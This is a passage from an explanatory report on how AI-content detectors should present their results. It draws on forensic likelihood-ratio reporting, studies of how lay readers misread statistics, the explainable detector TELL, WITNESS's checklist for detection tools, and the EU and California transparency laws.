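The floor also means that a tiny change in the evidence can produce a large change in the report, which forensic statisticians call the cliff-edge effect. In a 1,000-word essay, about ten more words labeled AI can turn an asterisk into "20%" with highlighted sentences. Withholding an unreliable number is still better than printing it. The asterisk would be more useful if the report also gave the share of fully human essays that receive one, since an instructor could then judge how little it means.

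### How forensic scientists word their findings

Forensic laboratories have long had to explain uncertain evidence to people who aren't statisticians. In its guideline, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2015) asks experts to report a likelihood ratio. The expert estimates how probable the findings would be under each of two competing accounts, usually the prosecution's and the defense's, and reports the ratio of the two probabilities as a number, in words or both.

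The guideline forbids experts from stating the probability that either account is true. That probability depends on the other evidence in the case, which the laboratory should not weigh. If "98% AI-generated" means a probability, it breaks this rule, because the company behind the detector doesn't know how common AI essays are in a particular class or what else the instructor has found.

The next table shows ENFSI's illustrative scale. The examples in the last column use error rates from tests and examples described earlier.

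| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first account over the second | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A detector that flags AI and human texts equally often |
| 2 to 10 | Weak | A ScamAI flag on a war photograph (2) |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | A flag from Schnell's detector (19), or a hit for OpenAI's watermark in 150 words of text (80) |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | A flag from a detector with 90% sensitivity and 0.5% false positives (180) |
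| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | A flag from the best text detectors in the benchmarks of Desai and colleagues (9,700) |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong | A watermark score that chance produces once in 450,000 texts, if most marked texts reach it |
| Above 1 million | Extremely strong | A full DNA match |

ENFSI wants laboratories to use one scale for every kind of evidence, so that "strong" means the same for a shoeprint as for DNA. Detector companies have no common scale, and GPTZero's "highly confident" and Pangram's "High" describe different quantities.

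The approach is widely used. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), the institute has applied it to all its work since 2010. In the United States, SWGDAM (2025), a working group that advises the FBI on DNA testing, has guidelines for reporting likelihood ratios.

ENFSI also warns against answering an easier question than the one in dispute. Its example is a man accused of sexual assault who has the victim's DNA on his hands and says it came from ordinary social contact. Since nobody disputes whose DNA it is, a very large likelihood ratio for its source would not help the court decide whether he committed the assault, though the court might mistake it for evidence that he did.

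The student who had a chatbot translate her Vietnamese essay is in the same position. A flag could have a likelihood ratio of thousands on whether a chatbot chose the words. On whether the chatbot wrote the essay or only translated it, the ratio would be close to 1, because a good detector would flag the text in both cases. A sound report would say that the result doesn't help with the second question.

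### How lay people read likelihood ratios

Experiments with members of the public have been discouraging. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 papers in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* In many of these experiments, people estimated the odds that a suspect was guilty, or was the source of a trace, before and after hearing the evidence. Dividing the second estimate by the first shows how much weight they gave the evidence.

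That weight was nearly always too small. People often responded to a likelihood ratio of 1 million as if it were less than 10. Suppose an instructor treated a flag with a likelihood ratio of 9,700 as if the ratio were 10. If she started out 10% sure that the text was AI-generated, she would end up 53% sure instead of 99.9%. People tend to overestimate the evidence when they see "98%" and underestimate it when they see a likelihood ratio.

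Some of this is reasonable. A juror who thinks that laboratories mix up samples once in 100 cases has good reason to treat any reported match as having a likelihood ratio of about 100 at most. Some experiments also limited the answers people could give. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, showed 541 people either DNA or shoeprint evidence. When people answered in odds, a ratio of 1 million for a shoeprint moved them no more than a ratio of 100, perhaps because they doubted that a shoeprint could be so informative. People shown DNA evidence did distinguish between the two ratios.

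Wording can even reverse how people interpret a result. In experiments by Kristy Martire and colleagues, some people who heard that evidence gave "weak or limited" support for guilt became less inclined to believe the suspect was guilty. An academic panel might similarly take "weak support for AI use" as a point in the student's favor. ENFSI's solution is to name both explanations, so that the sentence reads "slightly more probable if a chatbot wrote this than if the student did". Morrison and colleagues found no study that had tested that kind of sentence.

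Another common mistake is the prosecutor's fallacy, which treats the likelihood ratio as the odds of guilt. A reader who learns that a detector is 90 times more likely to flag an AI essay than a human one may conclude that the odds are 90 to 1 that AI wrote a flagged essay, even where AI essays are so rare that the odds are about even.

Explaining what likelihood ratios mean seems to help people very little. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people videos of expert testimony with or without an explanation. After an explanation, 7 of 232 people weighed the evidence correctly, compared with 2 of 272 without one. These counts exclude people who started from even odds, because the prosecutor's fallacy and correct reasoning give the same answer for them. The explanation didn't make the fallacy less common.

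Likelihood ratios help a specialist work out what a flag is worth, but they are hard for an instructor to use without translation. Counts are probably better for instructors, as long as they include the base rate. An instructor who reads "We wrongly flag 10 of 1,000 human essays" may still conclude that a flagged student has a 1% chance of being innocent. That mistake is harder to make with "If 10 of 1,000 essays are by AI, we flag 9 of them and about 10 of the others."

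### Why detectors are harder to report than DNA

A detector's error rates can change whenever its maker updates the model, a new text generator comes out or a different group of people uses the detector. By contrast, a laboratory can estimate how rare a DNA profile is from population data that stay valid for years.

Turnitin updated its detector in October 2025 and February 2026. An update doesn't change old reports, so an instructor has to resubmit an essay to see the new score. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned staff that a draft submitted before an update and a final version submitted after it might get different scores. A student could therefore appear to have added AI text between drafts without doing so. Turnitin also uses separate models for different languages, so the error rate for English is a poor guide to the error rate for Turkish.

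The free detector Fast-DetectGPT has performed very differently in different tests. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher AI score than a random human text. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Creo and Ranganath list four published results for Fast-DetectGPT: 0.99 from its makers, then 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46 from other researchers. With results this varied, no single likelihood ratio could describe a flag from it.

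ENFSI's guideline advises experts to check how much the likelihood ratio changes across plausible probabilities, and not to evaluate the evidence if they can't assign a ratio. For a detector, the number of comparable human texts in the test limits how strongly anyone can word a flag. The table assumes a detector that catches 90% of AI texts and flags none of the human texts in the test, and it uses the highest false-positive rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence.

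| Human texts tested, none flagged | False-positive rate could be as high as | Likelihood ratio is at least | Safe wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3.5 | Weak |
| 30 | 9.5% | 9.5 | Weak |
| 330 | 0.9% | 100 | Moderately strong |
| 3,300 | 0.09% | 1,000 | Strong |

A college that wants to call a flag "strong" evidence needs to test the detector on thousands of human-written essays from its own students, and repeat the test after each update. Few colleges could do that alone, but a company could keep one version of its detector available to them for a whole academic year, so that a test in September would still apply in May.

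### Showing the evidence behind a verdict

The detector TELL, which Creo and Ranganath released in May 2026, gives reasons along with its score. It copies out the text, marks passages that look human or AI-written, and writes a reason and a score for each before giving its verdict. In one example, an AI-written text describes a file-sharing system with two servers, one of which acts as both server and client. TELL marks the contradiction, which a reader can check in the text.

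Creo and Ranganath built TELL from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model by OpenAI. They first taught it the format with about 2,300 annotated examples, most of them by GPT-5.5. At that stage it could mark up a text but could hardly recognize AI writing. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct labels and reasons that another language model rated credible.

On 5,000 test texts, half of them written by AI, TELL had an AUROC of 0.93. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 64% of the AI texts, compared with 58% for an open Pangram model and 4% for MAGE. A flag at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 64, which is "moderate" on ENFSI's scale. The test included no commercial detectors, and the best of those did much better on other benchmarks.

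Creo and Ranganath measured the quality of TELL's reasons by comparing its comments on 200 documents with 1,000 comments by human experts. Five language models judged the comments without knowing their source, using criteria that included how concrete, plausible and falsifiable each one was. They preferred TELL's comments 72% of the time.

This is weak evidence that the reasons help people. The judges were AI models, including GPT-OSS-120B, the model from which TELL was built. TELL's comments were also longer on average. All five judges preferred TELL at least 66% of the time, so the shared origin can't explain the whole result. But the comparison did not test whether a comment led anyone to the right verdict. Creo and Ranganath say they could not afford a test with human judges.

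A detector's reason can also be accurate but weak evidence of AI writing. People contradict themselves too, so the file-sharing error points to AI only if AI makes such errors more often than people who write about file sharing do. TELL doesn't give that comparison. When Creo and Ranganath examined texts that TELL had misjudged, they often couldn't find any telltale signs. This suggests that a detector required to explain every verdict will sometimes have to give a made-up reason.

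### Do reasons improve judgment?

Creo and Ranganath acknowledge that explanations can anchor people to an answer even when it is wrong. They cite a study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Creo and Ranganath tried to counter this by training TELL to point out signs of human writing as well as signs of AI.

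Whether extra trust does harm depends on how often the flags are right. Suppose showing reasons for a flag leads instructors to accept 95% of correct flags instead of 90%, and 70% of wrong flags instead of 50%. If 95 of every 100 flags are right, instructors accept about five more correct flags and one more wrong one. If only 48 of every 100 are right, they accept about two more correct flags and ten more wrong ones.

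There are also arguments for giving reasons with a result. Creo and Ranganath cite research in which people who often use chatbots for writing recognized AI text accurately, and they suggest that TELL could teach other readers what to look for. A reason gives an accused student something more specific to answer than a percentage, whereas Newby, at Adelphi, could only counter one percentage with another.

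A good experiment would give instructors essays whose authorship the researchers know, including some human essays that the detector wrongly flags. Half would see only the score, and half would also see the reasons for it. If the reasons help, the second group should reject more of the wrong flags without rejecting more of the correct ones. Instructors feeling more confident would not be evidence that the reasons help.

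### WITNESS's checklist

anlen and Wojciak (2025), in *TRIED*, wrote a checklist for the makers of detection tools on behalf of WITNESS. It covers six areas: performance on real-world files, transparency, accessibility, fairness, durability, and how well a tool fits with other methods of verification. Several items concern how a tool reports its results. It should:

- describe degrees of manipulation instead of labeling files "real" or "fake";
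- give more context than a confidence score;
- say what kinds of content it can analyze and what limits its performance, such as poor file quality or an unfamiliar language;
- point to the moment, region or file information that suggests AI;
- offer useful information even when the result is inconclusive;
- say when its makers last updated it.

That fifth item matters in practice. According to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, 36% of the cases its response force analyzed produced no reliable result, for reasons such as poor file quality or unrepresentative training data.

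The checklist gives little weight to the items about how users should interpret results, which are worth only 15 of its 177 points. Developers grade their own tools, with up to 3 points for each of 59 items, and a total above 143 makes a tool "truly effective". A tool could therefore score zero on all the interpretation items and still reach 162 with full marks elsewhere. The items include documenting performance, but not showing users the false-positive rate for files like theirs. The checklist is more useful as a list of questions to ask a company than as a grade.

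anlen and Wojciak also point out that too much detail can help people evade a detector. They recommend publishing what a tool can detect and broadly what its makers trained it on, but not the exact patterns it looks for. A false-positive rate gives away none of those patterns, so this is no reason to withhold it.

### Publishing every result

The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* (2024) advises journalists to say which tools they used, what the tools' known limits are and how they interpreted the confidence levels. It describes tests of public detectors that WITNESS staff ran in February 2024. One tool rated a downloaded copy of a fake robocall in President Biden's voice 74% likely to be fake. When the testers played the call aloud and recorded it, the tool rated the recording highly likely to be real. Journalists should therefore also report which copy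 they tested.

Some coverage of Netanyahu's café video followed this practice by setting the experts' differing results beside the older recording of the café. Readers could see that the case for the video being real didn't depend on the detectors. A journalist who had published only the clean result would have been right, but skeptics could easily have replied with their screenshot of Hive's 96.9% score.

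Publishing every score also prevents selective reporting, at least when the newsroom chooses its tools before seeing any results. But most readers don't know how to combine four conflicting percentages, so the journalist needs to include a sentence explaining what the scores mean together.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that machines can detect it as AI-made. The marks must be as reliable and robust as is technically feasible. This duty doesn't apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied. People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU gave generators already on the market a few extra months to add the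 marks.

California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free public tool that checks whether their own system made or altered an image, video or audio recording. The requirement does not cover text. The legislature moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

Neither law governs how a detector words its verdict or requires it to publish an error rate. California's comes closer, because it requires the free tool to show any information it finds about the system that made the file. The result can be a statement such as "this company's image generator made or altered this file", which is more informative than a percentage. But a clean result from such a tool covers only one company's products. Neither duty applies to GPTZero, Hive and other independent classifiers unless their makers also run a generator,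 so the companies and their customers still decide how to report the scores that cause most of the trouble.

### Rewriting "98% AI-generated"

A good report states what question the result answers, how often the detector is wrong on similar material, what the result can't show and what to check next. The two examples below use invented figures. In the first, a college has tested the detector on its own students' work, and the score is the share of sentences flagged.

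> The detector labeled 98% of the sentences in this essay as similar to AI writing, which does not mean there is a 98% chance that AI wrote the essay. We tested this version of the detector on 600 essays that our students wrote under supervision and 600 that chatbots wrote on the same questions. It flagged 6 of the students' essays and 540 of the chatbots'. If 100 of every 1,000 essays handed in here are AI-written, about 90 of every 99 flags are right. If only 10 are, about 9 of every 19 are right. The result can't show whose ideas these are, whether the student used a translation or grammar tool, or whether they broke a rule. Before making any allegation, we recommend asking the student to explain two of the essay's arguments and comparing the essay with their supervised writing.

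The college gives two base rates because it doesn't know the true one, and the instructor can judge which is closer. Supervised essays are an imperfect comparison, since students may write more formally at home. The report would be better if the college could add essays written at home before ChatGPT.

In the second example, a newsroom has a picture that supposedly shows a missile strike, and one classifier has rated it "98% AI-generated".

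> One of four detectors flagged this picture, with a score of 98%, and the other three did not. We chose all four before we saw any results. The score means that the picture resembles AI images the tool has learned from. In our tests, the tool that flagged it wrongly flagged 24 of 300 genuine news photographs copied from social media and caught 210 of 300 AI pictures. We found no watermark, but many generators don't add one we can read. These results can't show whether the strike happened, where or when someone took the picture, or whether an editing app caused the flag. We therefore consider the picture unverified, not fake. The next steps are to look for the earliest copy, ask the person who posted it for the original file, and search for the same scene from another angle.

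The flag alone multiplies the odds that the picture is AI-generated by 8.75. If each of the three tools that found nothing catches half of AI pictures and wrongly flags 8% of real ones, and their errors are independent, all four results together multiply the odds by only about 1.4. A newsroom that posted only the 98% would have made almost no evidence look like certainty.

Readers outside the newsroom need a shorter version that still makes sense as a screenshot. A newsroom could write, "We have not been able to verify this picture. One of four AI detectors flagged it, and that tool also flags about 8 in 100 real news photographs." The error rate is in the same sentence as the flag, so it is hard to crop out.
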